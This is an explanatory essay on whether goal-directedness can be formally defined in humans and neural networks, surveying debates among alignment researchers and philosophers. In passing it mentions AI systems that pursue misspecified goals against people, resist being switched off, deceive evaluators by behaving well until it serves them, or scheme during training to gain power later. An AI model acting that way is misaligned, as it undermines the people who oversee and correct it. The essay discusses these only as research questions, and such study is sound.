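# Can goal-directedness be formalised in humans and neural networks?

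## The question and the ideas it rests on

Goal-directedness is the property of acting to bring about some outcome. A person walking to a shop for milk is goal-directed, and most people would say the same of a mouse hunting for food. It is less clear whether a chess program or a chatbot is goal-directed. People explain and predict one another's actions by their goals, and they increasingly explain artificial intelligence (AI) systems the same way, but there is no agreed definition of what it takes for a system to pursue a goal. Several researchers have tried to give a formal account, meaning a definition, measure or theory precise enough to compute with or prove things from.

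Others doubt that anyone will succeed. In 2020 Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), published a forum post on how to define goal-directedness. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that called the prospect of formalising goal-directedness in humans "pretty hopeless". Ngo saw little reason to expect neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, to be much easier. Ngo added that, fortunately, humans already have sophisticated mental machinery for reasoning about other agents without mathematics. Each of these three claims could be true or false independently of the others.

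The claim about people is that no formal account of their goal-directedness is likely to work. The claim about neural networks compares them with people, and it could be false even if the claim about people is true, because a researcher can read every number inside a network, rerun it from the same starting point and alter one part at a time. Nobody can do this with a living brain. The remark about ordinary understanding is meant as a consolation. If people already reason well about other agents, they have less need for a formal account. How much less depends on whether this ability, which people use mainly on one another, also works on neural networks.

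In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi wrote that the main way the whole approach could fail is if the behaviour of goal-directed systems cannot be formalised. Shimi had seen no convincing argument that formalising it was impossible, and expected at least some progress.

### Why researchers wanted a definition

The exchange grew out of a series of posts by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in late 2018 and early 2019. A common argument for worrying about advanced AI was that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against people. Shah (2018) called this the Misspecified Goal argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. The argument assumes that the systems will have goals. Shah asked whether an advanced AI must pursue goals, and whether one that did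 not would be safer.

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, answered no to the first question. An algorithm can select actions without searching through them and rating their consequences, and nothing about intelligence itself rules this out. Shah still thought it quite likely that economic pressure would produce goal-directed systems by default, so he urged researchers to look for alternatives. One was an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense, so that it would not stop its user from changing the instruction. Another was a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task.

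Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, did not define "goal-directed" and admitted to leaving the category to "fuzzy intuitions". Intuitions are enough to judge a robot that only twitches, since hardly anyone would say it has a goal, but they are not enough to judge some of the designs that Shah hoped might be safer. One such design always takes the action its human overseer would approve of most. A reader of Shah's first post asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal. Shah came to agree that such a system should not count as lacking goals, but maintained that it differs in some important way from a system with a goal of its own. Without a definition, it is hard to say what that difference is or which of two designs is less goal-directed.

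John Wentworth, another alignment researcher who commented on Shimi's post, thought that this focus on AI missed the more important case of humans. Alignment aims to build AI that does what humans want, which assumes that humans have goals, so we can't properly ask whether an AI is aligned without a model in which humans want things. Wentworth's earlier post, *Alignment as Translation*, approached the matter differently. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, it argued that when AI systems come close to knowing everything, what limits their usefulness is the interface through which people specify what the systems should do. On this view, if Ngo is right about humans, the problem affects more than the classification of machines, because the target of alignment can't be stated precisely either. Shimi agreed that an account should cover humans but expected to learn more by studying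 simpler systems first.

Researchers also disagreed about how useful a formal account would be. In the comments on Shah's 2019 post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, argued that the existing mathematical theory of goal-directed agents might one day let people reason rigorously about whether such an agent is safe. Shah would have preferred a formal solution, other things being equal, but thought there was no time for one and that an adequate informal solution would very likely be enough. Dai replied that a theory also improves informal thinking. Dai's example was the relation between an AI that accepts correction and one that pursues goals, which was confusing even to think about. Shah strongly agreed, and called this confusion the biggest drawback of trying to build AI without goals.

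The question has since become more pressing. A December 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes rival predictions about what will drive powerful AI systems: reward for its own sake, a patchwork of patterns that depend on context, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Choosing among these predictions requires some idea of what would count as evidence that a system has a goal. But in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined the two obvious ways to get such evidence, watching what a system does and searching its internal states, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

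### Policies, utility functions and networks

Suppose a mouse stands at a fork in a maze, looking for cheese. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At this fork, the mouse's policy might give 0.9 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right. A complete policy covers every fork, smell and state of hunger the mouse could experience, so it describes everything the mouse would do, even in situations that never arise. An observer who watches fifty runs sees only a sample of this behaviour.

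A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Give cheese 10, a crumb 3 and nothing 0. Say that the left arm holds cheese with probability 0.8 and is otherwise empty, while the right arm always holds a crumb. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

- left: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
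- right: 1 × 3 = 3

A mouse that maximises expected utility therefore turns left. The policy describes what the mouse does, and the utility function describes what it prefers. Saying that the mouse has a goal means that its preference somehow accounts for its behaviour. It is difficult to say how because, as Shah pointed out, for any policy there is some utility function that fits it.

A neural network can also control a simulated mouse in the maze. A neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic units, and the strength of each connection between units is an adjustable number called a weight. This network receives a picture of the maze and produces a probability for each move, so it computes a policy. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network through many mazes and adjusts the weights so that moves that led to cheese become more probable. This way of training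 is called reinforcement learning, and the signal that marks success is called the reward.

Programmers choose what to reward, but the trained network may pursue something else, or nothing at all. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is to the left in every training maze. A network that heads for cheese and one that just turns left would then earn the same reward.

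### The intentional stance

Most people would predict the real mouse's behaviour without any of this apparatus. They would reason that it wants the cheese and can smell that the cheese is on the left, so it will go left. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which the observer treats a system as having beliefs and goals and works out what it would be rational for the system to do. He compared it with two other stances. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates what the system will do from the laws of physics, which no one could do in practice for a mouse. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what the parts are for, as an engineer does when treating a circuit as a set of logic gates and ignoring the voltages.

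The intentional stance takes little effort to use, and it often yields a useful prediction where the physical and design stances yield none. A club player facing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen cannot foresee Carlsen's moves but can foresee who will win. Dennett applied the stance very widely, even to thermostats, and suggested that an observer should move up to it from the other two only when doing so makes prediction more accurate or easier. Dennett also concluded that the systems that really have beliefs and desires are just those whose behaviour we can predict well by taking the stance, and that nobody needs to find a separate item inside the mouse that is its desire for cheese. Shimi favoured this approach to goal-directedness.

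Shah noticed that success with the stance can be interpreted in two ways. It may reflect the observer's ignorance, as when people explained rain and wind by the will of gods until they had better models. Or it may show that assuming the system has a goal predicts its behaviour in new situations with high accuracy. The Misspecified Goal argument is much stronger under the second interpretation. Under the first, applying the argument means extending a rough, stopgap model to extreme scenarios, where people ought to be far less sure of it.

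### Three things a formal account could be

Ngo did not specify what kind of formalisation was hopeless, and the word covers at least three different achievements.

Formalising goal-directedness might mean giving a yes-or-no definition, which sorts systems into those that pursue goals and those that do not. Shah found problems with an obvious candidate, which counts a system as goal-directed if it searches over possible actions and takes the one that scores best on some measure. A program that picks actions because their names begin with the letter "A" can meet this definition, though it seems to pursue nothing. The definition also leaves out many humans who are goal-directed, because, as Shah put it, there is no goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose what to do.

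It might instead mean a measure of degree. A crude measure for the mouse at the fork would compare how often it reaches the cheese with how often a mouse turning at random would. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) uses a continuum from simple dynamical systems through living organisms to current AI, and proposes intervening on a system to test whether it stores a goal or only appears to. Degrees need not fall on a single scale. Shimi conceded to Ngo that a complete formalisation seemed impossible, and hoped for a partial order, in which only some pairs of systems can be ranked. Some components of goal-directedness, such as how focused a system is, might come in degrees, while others might be either present or absent.

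The most demanding achievement would be a theory that predicts, from a system and its goal, what the system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Shah's informal characterisation is that there is some goal for which one can predict what a goal-directed agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. Shah's example was a pair of programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules by looking ahead, and the other looks up its move in a table that lists a reply to every position. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The program that looks ahead still plays perfectly, while the program with the table loses to almost anybody. The fear that an AI would stop people from switching it off is likewise a prediction about a new situation drawn from a supposed goal. Shah knew that the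 characterisation was incomplete, because everything would qualify as goal-directed if "carry out exactly this policy" counted as a goal, and Shah had no theoretical way to exclude it.

Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. The two maze networks, one that heads for cheese and one that turns left, both reach the cheese every time in the training mazes, so a measure of cheese-seeking that uses only those mazes gives them the same top score. But when the cheese is on the right, the left-turning network moves away from it. Similarly, an engineer using a yes-or-no definition might establish that a network searches over actions and still not know what it is searching for. A theory could also predict a mouse's movements very well without settling how strongly a creature must pursue an outcome to count as goal-directed.

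A measure that works on small networks would be a real formal achievement, but Ngo could accept it and still doubt that anyone will derive a person's next decision from a precise statement of that person's goals. Answering Shah's question about safety mostly requires an account that predicts behaviour, because the dangerous situations are likely to be ones the designers never tried. Wentworth's question is harder still to answer, because people often fail to get what they want, sometimes through their own mistakes, and an account of human goals has to allow for that.

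## Is goal-directedness a matter of behaviour or of inner process?

In the 2020 post that drew Ngo's comment, Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on what a system does. On a behavioural definition like this, two systems that always act alike are equally goal-directed. They can differ on a structural definition, which depends on the process that produces their actions. The choice of definition determines whether a formalisation has to describe a system's policy or the process that produces it.

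### Shimi's argument

Shimi started from Shah's questions about whether advanced AI must pursue goals and whether AI without them would be safer. The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers want a notion of goal-directedness in order to predict how safe a system will be and how competitive, meaning how well it holds its own against rival designs.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what the system does.
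3. Goal-directedness should therefore depend only on what the system does.

Shimi reasoned that if inner structure also counted, two systems could be equally safe and competitive yet differ in goal-directedness, which would contradict the pattern the prediction relies on. Shimi acknowledged that this argument assumes each level of goal-directedness has its own level of safety and competitiveness.

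Shimi used "behaviour" to mean the complete policy, which nobody could record in full. Researchers usually have the source code or a network's weights, and Shimi thought they should use these to work out how the system would act. Inner structure would then help them compute goal-directedness without being part of its definition. Shimi admitted having made the mistake of opening up a network to look for the place where its goals are.

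The claim about safety is hard to dispute when behaviour covers so much, because if an AI would harm nobody in any situation, its internal workings give no further reason to worry. The claim about competitiveness is weaker, because competitiveness also depends on what a system costs to build and run, and two systems that behave the same way can differ enormously in cost. Shimi accepted that people care about some things besides behaviour, such as a person's well-being, but did not count goal-directedness among them.

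Wentworth wanted the concept mainly for humans, and thought it much less clear that a definition for that purpose should be behavioural. He suggested that if Shimi needed only a narrower notion for questions about AI, it might be better to give it another name.

Wentworth also objected to the inference itself. For example, a doctor might look for an infection to predict whether a patient will run a fever. A fever is just a high body temperature, whereas an infection is one of the things that can cause it. Wentworth argued that goals likewise cause behaviour, which then does the harm. Different causes can have the same effect, so a definition of the cause may have to mention features that make no difference to the effect. Goals are also not the only cause of danger. An AI that pursued nothing could still, like a nuclear weapon, make large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop.

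### Anger, real and feigned

Ngo made a similar objection, using anger as an example. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether they are safe to be around. But two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, if one is also tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. Goal-directedness could likewise be one of several influences on safety, in which case two systems could differ in it and still be equally safe.

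Ngo added that defining anger by behaviour would miss important parts of it. Angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry. Shimi replied that it depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer who wants to predict whether Ngo will throw a punch doesn't need to distinguish real from feigned anger if Ngo would act the same way in both cases.

This reply is stronger than it first looks, because "exactly the same" covers every possible situation. Someone who feigns anger in a meeting will usually drop it when alone, or when it stops being useful, so the pretender's complete policy differs from the angry person's. Feigning is therefore a strong objection to judging anger from a few hours of observation, but a much weaker one to defining anger by everything a person would ever do. The problem with such a definition is that nobody has access to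 all of that behaviour.

Behaviour and goals can also diverge in AI systems. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for not relying on behavioural tests alone. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a system with harmful goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. When a commenter on *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* raised the problem of deception, Shimi replied that a deceptive system must eventually act on its real goal to achieve it. This defends the definition, but it doesn't help much when someone has to decide whether to release a system before it has done so.

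Shimi conceded to Ngo that the original argument "probably fails", and later accepted all of Wentworth's criticisms except the one about putting humans first. Shimi kept the conclusion that two systems with the same behaviour should get the same degree of goal-directedness, whether or not anyone can compute it. Shimi admitted having no conclusive argument for this and proposed trying it to see whether it failed. In the later post, Shimi called the earlier ideas confused and denied being a behaviourist, someone who holds that talk of mental states is unnecessary. Shimi also gave a more modest reason to study behaviour. Even a structural definition has to pick out structures that make a system act in certain ways, so its supporters need to know what those ways are.

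Shimi and Ngo disagreed partly because they meant different things by "inside". Shimi meant source code and physical brain states, while Ngo meant a more abstract description of the process, such as "it searches through possible games and picks moves that do well in many of them". Such a description leaves out most of the code but still covers more than behaviour. After discussing the exchange with another researcher, Shimi interpreted Ngo as saying that behaviour is what matters, but that extracting anything useful from it requires normative assumptions about how a system's goals relate to its actions. Behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions, since every policy fits some utility function. Ngo doubted that searching for "the definition" was worthwhile. People think about goal-directedness in terms of both thought and behaviour, which Ngo saw as two levels of description of one pattern.

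### Systems that act alike

Behavioural and structural definitions give different results only if two systems can act alike but work differently. The standard example is a table that lists the right response to every possible history of inputs. Shimi openly accepted that a system containing a big lookup table and one containing a little man who thinks are equally goal-directed if they always act the same way.

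Many people find this absurd, since looking up an answer seems nothing like wanting something. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine, now known as Blockhead, to argue that intelligent behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo described a version that stores the best action for every sequence of inputs lasting less than a million years. It would act like an ideal superintelligence throughout that time without doing anything that resembles thinking. Ngo concluded that an idealised version of a process can be different in kind from the process itself.

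Ngo replied that the table should not influence the definition either way, because no such table could exist, and so did not use it to refute Shimi. Tic-tac-toe needs only a small table, since there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks. But suppose a system receives a yes or a no at each step and its response may depend on everything it has received so far. After 300 steps there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table that acted like a person would have to cover far more histories. Ngo compared demanding a definition that handles such a table to telling a rocket engineer that "length" must still make sense for parts moving at the speed of light.

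One reader of Ngo's post objected that a thought experiment doesn't have to describe a machine anyone could build, and that extreme cases are useful in philosophy, as they are in mathematics. The objection is fair if the aim is to define goal-directedness for every conceivable system, but weaker if the aim is to assess systems people might actually build, as both Ngo and Shimi wanted to do.

A lookup table small enough to fit inside a computer cannot cover every input. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that a system with such a table can only interpolate crudely when it meets unfamiliar data or receives a new kind of goal. Shah's table of tic-tac-toe replies failed in this way under the reversed rules. A definition based on complete behaviour can therefore separate Shah's two players, so they are not a counterexample to Shimi. In the comments on *Intuitions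 about goal-directed behavior*, a reader suggested that goal-directedness went into making the table even if there is none inside it. Shah agreed that some goal must pick out this behaviour from all the possible ones, but said the goal need not be inside the AI.

Ngo's stronger underlying claim was that it is impossible to build two generally intelligent systems that always act alike unless they think in basically the same way. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers some mathematical support. It proves that a system whose average performance across structured families of prediction tasks is close to the best possible must contain certain predictive information. Under suitable conditions, the representations in different systems must also match, up to a reversible recoding. But the theorems concern the information a system must have about its world, not its goals, and the structure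 they guarantee depends on the tasks. Two systems could still hold the same information and use it differently.

Two systems can behave identically but work differently without either being an impossible table. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of finite automata, very simple machines that read a string of symbols, move from state to state and accept or reject the string. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A non-deterministic automaton may allow several, and it accepts the string if any possible route ends in acceptance. A deterministic automaton can match it on every string by tracking all the routes at once. However, it may need many more states, as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to match a machine with 10. Automata are not generally intelligent, so the example does not refute Ngo's claim, but the claim needs an argument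 about intelligence in particular.

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that systems directed at the same goal may realise it in radically different ways, so there may be no common inner feature for a structural definition to mention. They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow, so examining the mouse alone would not reveal that its goal is cheese.

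### AlphaGo with and without its search

Ngo's more realistic example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The full program explores many possible continuations of a game and chooses moves that do well in a lot of them. One of its parts, the value network, estimates from a board position who is likely to win. A simple program can use this network to choose moves without the wider search, by scoring the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best score. Ngo noted that the network is still very good at Go when used this way, but that it would be wrong to describe it as searching through many games.

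An observer who saw only the moves would struggle to tell which version was playing. Someone who knew which it was could predict its moves better, especially in positions that neither version had encountered before. If the obvious move loses to an unusual reply ten moves later, the search may find that reply, but the network will detect the danger only if it learned in training to recognise positions of that kind.

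This is a strong case for looking inside, and Shimi had already granted it by saying that knowledge of the inner process lets an observer extrapolate behaviour. It is compatible with a behavioural definition, because if the two versions choose differently on unseen positions, their complete policies differ, and the definition may give them different degrees of goal-directedness. The two researchers therefore agreed that one should find out how AlphaGo works and use that to predict what it will do.

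They still disagreed about where to begin. In a later exchange, Ngo preferred an account that predicts a system's behaviour from its training, even before anyone has observed the system. Ngo's reasons were that there were no human-level AI systems to observe at the time, that observed behaviour might be deceptive, and that anyone who found a dangerous goal would need to know how training had produced it. Shimi thought researchers first needed a definition they could check in a given system, and could then ask which kinds of training produce goal-directedness. Ngo replied that in practice researchers have to do both together, using examples to correct the definition as they develop it.

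### Five properties

In January 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that approached the problem from another side. They collected what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness and extracted five tests for any proposed definition:

- **What goals are.** Goals cannot include every possible utility function, or everything would have one. They must come from a restricted set, or be something else, such as conditions stated in the system's own concepts.
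- **Explainability.** The more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation by goals should improve on a mechanical one, in accuracy and in effort.
- **Generalisation.** A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
- **Far-sightedness.** A more goal-directed system should take account of consequences further in the future.
- **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should pursue that goal.

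The three writers claimed only that a good definition of goal-directedness should satisfy all five or explain why it doesn't, not that all five are true. Far-sightedness has the weakest support. They found it almost entirely in work on AI alignment, while Dennett and the psychologists would count a creature that considers only the next few seconds as goal-directed. The link with efficiency is also open to doubt. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proposed a system called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the best. It is deliberately less efficient but may still reach its goal in most cases.

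Three familiar systems show how the tests work: a thermostat, a person going out for milk, and a chess program that searches ahead.

| | Thermostat | Person | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the room near 20 °C | Get milk, among many other things | Win the game |
| Gain from explaining by goals | Small: the switching rule is just as simple | Very large | Large for the result, smaller for the exact move |
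| Adapts to change | To a cold night, not to reversed wiring | To a closed shop, by trying another or asking a neighbour | To any legal position, but to nothing off the board |
| Looks ahead | No | Sometimes by years | To the end of the game at most |
| Efficiency | Fair | Uneven | Very high |

The thermostat comes last on most rows, as one would expect, but neither the person nor the chess program is ahead overall. The person adapts to far more and looks much further ahead, while the chess program pursues its one goal more efficiently than any person. Ranking them on a single scale would require deciding how much efficiency makes up for a lack of foresight, and the five tests provide no way to decide that.

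A commenter on the review thought the method was backwards, and argued that researchers should look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and that if there is none, those arguments are wrong. Shimi agreed that the aim was to assess the arguments, but thought it very hard to show directly that no suitable definition exists. Shimi was betting that if the arguments failed for a precise version of what people ordinarily mean by goal-directedness, they would probably fail in general.

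### Formalising the parts

Ngo also offered a list, this one of inner traits: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, concern for large-scale and long-term effects, internal unity and flexibility. Ngo treated each as a matter of degree and gave no formula for any. Shimi did not expect to formalise the whole, but thought some components, perhaps most, could probably be formalised. *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, by Shimi, Collman and colleagues, collected early attempts to do this.

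One of them is *Focus*, in which Shimi tried to separate how hard a system is trying from how well it does. When AlphaGo plays AlphaZero, a stronger program, it consistently loses, yet it seems no less directed at winning than before. To compute the focus of a policy π towards a goal G, where G is a set of states of the world:

1. Define a reward of 1 in every state that belongs to G and 0 in all others.
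2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce from this reward, including the poor ones from early in training. Call this set Pol(G).
3. Measure the distance from π to the nearest policy in Pol(G), for instance by counting the situations in which the two choose different actions.

Focus increases as the distance shrinks. Because Pol(G) includes half-trained policies, a weak Go player can be close to one of them and so have high focus on winning. The definition is entirely behavioural, since it depends only on the policies and not on what produces them.

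Shimi and the commenters soon found problems. Training can start from any policy, so if zero training counts, every policy belongs to Pol(G) and has maximal focus on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring the training to update its estimate for every state at least once. A commenter objected that a program that had visited every state in Go would be extremely capable, so this requirement would reintroduce competence, which Shimi wanted to leave out. The measure also favours broader goals. A robot intent on fetching bananas has at least as much focus on "fetch bananas or win at chess", and every policy has maximal focus on the goal that includes all states. Shimi proposed giving such trivial goals less weight, but didn't give a precise rule for how much.

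Another commenter's example shows the limits of behaviour more directly. In a row of 1,000 rooms, an agent can either move on to the next room or return to the first. One agent is trained with a reward in room 500 and another with a reward in room 501. Both walk forward, collect the reward and start again, and the only difference that matters is what they do in room 500. They agree in about 99.9 per cent of situations, so each has almost maximal focus on the other's goal. Shimi suggested that behaviour might not be enough to tell the two goals apart. By the end of the discussion, Shimi doubted that reinforcement learning was the right tool for defining focus, but still believed that it could be computed in some way.

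## The general case for doubt, and the replies

The faults in a measure such as focus may only be a reason to try a different measure. Ngo's pessimism was more general and predated the exchange with Shimi. In a 2018 essay, Ngo criticised a mindset called "realism about rationality" and linked this criticism to doubts about mathematical research on agents. Ngo considered the mindset common in the rationalist community, a largely online group interested in reasoning and AI. Ngo has since given up much of that position, but that alone doesn't make the argument wrong.

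### Momentum and fitness

The essay compared three concepts used to describe and predict things. The first was momentum, an object's mass times its velocity, about which one can prove theorems. The second was evolutionary fitness, roughly an organism's tendency to leave offspring. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but no biologist can write a short equation for it in terms of simpler traits. Ngo thought this was more than a gap in present knowledge. Whether thick fur helps an animal depends on the climate, the predators and the rest of the animal's body, so a formula for fitness would have to describe practically the whole organism and its surroundings.

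The third concept was intelligence. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks that intelligence is like momentum, and so expects a simple and powerful theory of it, including an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, mainly because every example we can study is messy, including human minds, animal minds and neural networks.

The doubt also covers goals, because such a theory would describe an agent as having consistent beliefs and goals. People already describe one another in roughly this way, and it works well in everyday life. Ngo asked what would happen if they described a far more intelligent agent this way. It might be like using Newton's physics at high speeds, where it is slightly wrong in ways that a better theory explains. Or it might be like a caveman using everyday physical intuitions to reason about outer space.

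Human intelligence copes with many problems that evolution never prepared it for, which suggests that something simple underlies it. Ngo replied that an animal can also be fit in an environment new to its species, and that this doesn't make fitness easy to formalise. This is fair, but it only removes one reason for expecting a simple theory. A system with messy parts can still follow a simple law. Nobody can track the molecules in a balloon, yet the pressure of the gas follows from its temperature, volume and number of molecules. Ngo offered the essay mainly to explain the position, and the analogy with fitness can't by itself show that goals don't follow a similarly simple law.

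In a later transcribed conversation, Ngo argued about messiness with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky relied heavily on the idea of consequentialism, by which he meant choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to. Ngo thought that the messiness of the real world predictably makes such high-level ideas less applicable. Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still apply, with some mess around them. He said that the human brain is large, "but the coherence in it is simple", and that this is why it could work in environments very different from the one it evolved in.

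Ngo objected that people often don't treat their own concepts, such as the rule against killing, as a means to an outcome. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only how poorly people understand the structure of their own minds. Someone can steer towards an outcome without thinking in those terms. When Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory, Yudkowsky said the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Apollo does show that human problem-solving is very general, but it is weaker evidence that each person involved had a simple goal of their own, because thousands of people worked on it towards a goal that a government had set.

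### A theory of evolution without a formula for fitness

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, accepted most of the comparison, agreeing that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but rejected the conclusion. Biologists treat fitness as very important even though nobody can write down its formula, and they needed a theory of evolution to explain why different animals have so much in common. Demski wanted the same kind of explanation for rational agents.

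An equation published by George Price in 1970 shows how there can be a general law about fitness without a formula for it. Let z be the value of some trait in a parent, w the number of offspring that parent has, and Δz the difference between the offspring's average trait and the parent's. Write w̄ for the average number of offspring. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is then

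Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term measures how much offspring differ from their parents, where E is the average over all parents.

Take 100 mice, 50 dark (z = 1) and 50 light (z = 0). Each dark mouse leaves 3 offspring and each light mouse leaves 1, all the same colour as their parent.

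- The average number of offspring is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.
- The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages: 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The first term is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and the second is 0.

The share of dark mice should therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.75, which matches the 150 dark mice out of 200 in the next generation. If one in ten of the dark parents' offspring were light, the second term would be 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1) / 2 = −0.075, and the share would rise only to 0.675.

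The calculation doesn't explain why dark mice leave three offspring. The reason may involve the colour of the soil, the eyesight of the local owls and many other things, which is the kind of complexity Ngo described. The law still holds, because it takes the numbers of offspring as given.

However, it holds so widely because it follows by algebra from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict how the dark mice will do after the owls leave. An equally general law about goals might be true of every agent and still not help anyone predict what a particular person will do.

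Evolutionary theory also has predictive laws. Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why so many species produce about as many males as females. If males become rare, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. This argument doesn't need a formula for any animal's fitness. Demski's reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who infers from the mess that no general theory is possible, but a weaker one to someone who wants to derive a person's next decision from a precise statement of their goals, because biology has nothing comparable.

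### What Ngo still doubted

Ngo found Demski's comments helpful and restated the position, saying that the essay had conflated knowing how a thing functions with knowing what it is. Someone can learn how voltage, current and resistance are related in a circuit without knowing that an electric current is a flow of electrons. That knowledge is enough for many purposes, but some puzzling cases make sense only to someone who knows what electricity is. Similarly, researchers might learn a great deal about how intelligence functions before they have a theory of what it is.

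The remaining disagreement was about what an agent would be like if its intelligence increased without bound. People who speak of rationality usually assume that perfect rationality is possible in principle. Ngo doubted that perfect rationality was well defined, even in the best theory anyone will ever find. Fitness is a good concept, but Ngo thought that "perfect fitness" made no sense, and was not sure whether thinking about animals that live forever would have helped anyone discover the theory of evolution. Ngo therefore expected researchers to learn what intelligence is by studying how it functions in actual minds.

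Demski replied that MIRI had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from existing theory and was trying to make it more realistic. One result was logical induction, a method by which a reasoner with limited computing power assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Ngo was not persuaded that anyone should start from the ideal, because he thought that scaling back an incoherent idea would not make it coherent. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, because probabilities and expected values help people with real gambles.

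Researchers have not settled this. *We are confused about agency*, a post by someone who works on the mathematical theory of agents, compares agency to biological life. Living things share some principles and physical limits, but their mechanisms vary greatly. The author doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and computing power. A commenter argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are lifted, much as newer theories in physics agree with older ones where those worked. The author replied that this describes what a clean theory would have to be like but doesn't show that one exists. This reply is logically sound, though the requirement would still help researchers reject bad candidates.

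### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Ngo's doubt comes from how complicated minds are. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a limit that would remain even if they were simple. In the 1970 essay "Mental Events", Davidson put forward three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
2. Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two, meaning a law with no exceptions.
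3. No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

The three claims look inconsistent. Davidson reconciled them by concluding that each mental event that interacts with the physical world is itself a physical event. The strict law covers that event only when it is described in physical terms, not mental ones.

The third principle is the one that matters for a formal account of goals. Suppose a woman picks up an umbrella. We infer that she believes it will rain, but only because we also assume that she wants to stay dry and doesn't intend to give the umbrella away. If she then does something that doesn't fit, we revise our view of her beliefs and desires so that she still seems broadly reasonable. A physicist measuring her brain doesn't adjust the results to make her seem reasonable. Davidson concluded that no strict law could link a belief or desire to a brain state, because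 we judge the two kinds of description by different standards.

This argument doesn't depend on our ignorance of the brain, so if it works, it also applies to any neural network that has beliefs and desires in Davidson's sense, even if we have access to every weight. That would remove part of the advantage that networks seem to have over people as objects of study.

A standard objection, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that strict laws are rare outside basic physics. For example, a river wears away the outer bank of a bend unless someone has lined the bank with concrete. Geologists do useful work with generalisations like this, and psychology may have to do the same. Davidson accepted that rough generalisations connect the mental with the physical and are useful in practice. His argument therefore counts against a theory that would read a person's goals off the brain without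 exception, but not against a measure that gives a probability or a degree, as most of the formal proposals do.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave Ngo's word "messy" a more specific meaning in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later. People who argue about AI risk often picture a mind with two parts, one that holds a goal and another that works out how to achieve whatever goal it is given. Carlsmith called a system built roughly like this cleanly goal-directed. In a messily goal-directed system, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger, and it is hard to separate the goals from the beliefs and skills.

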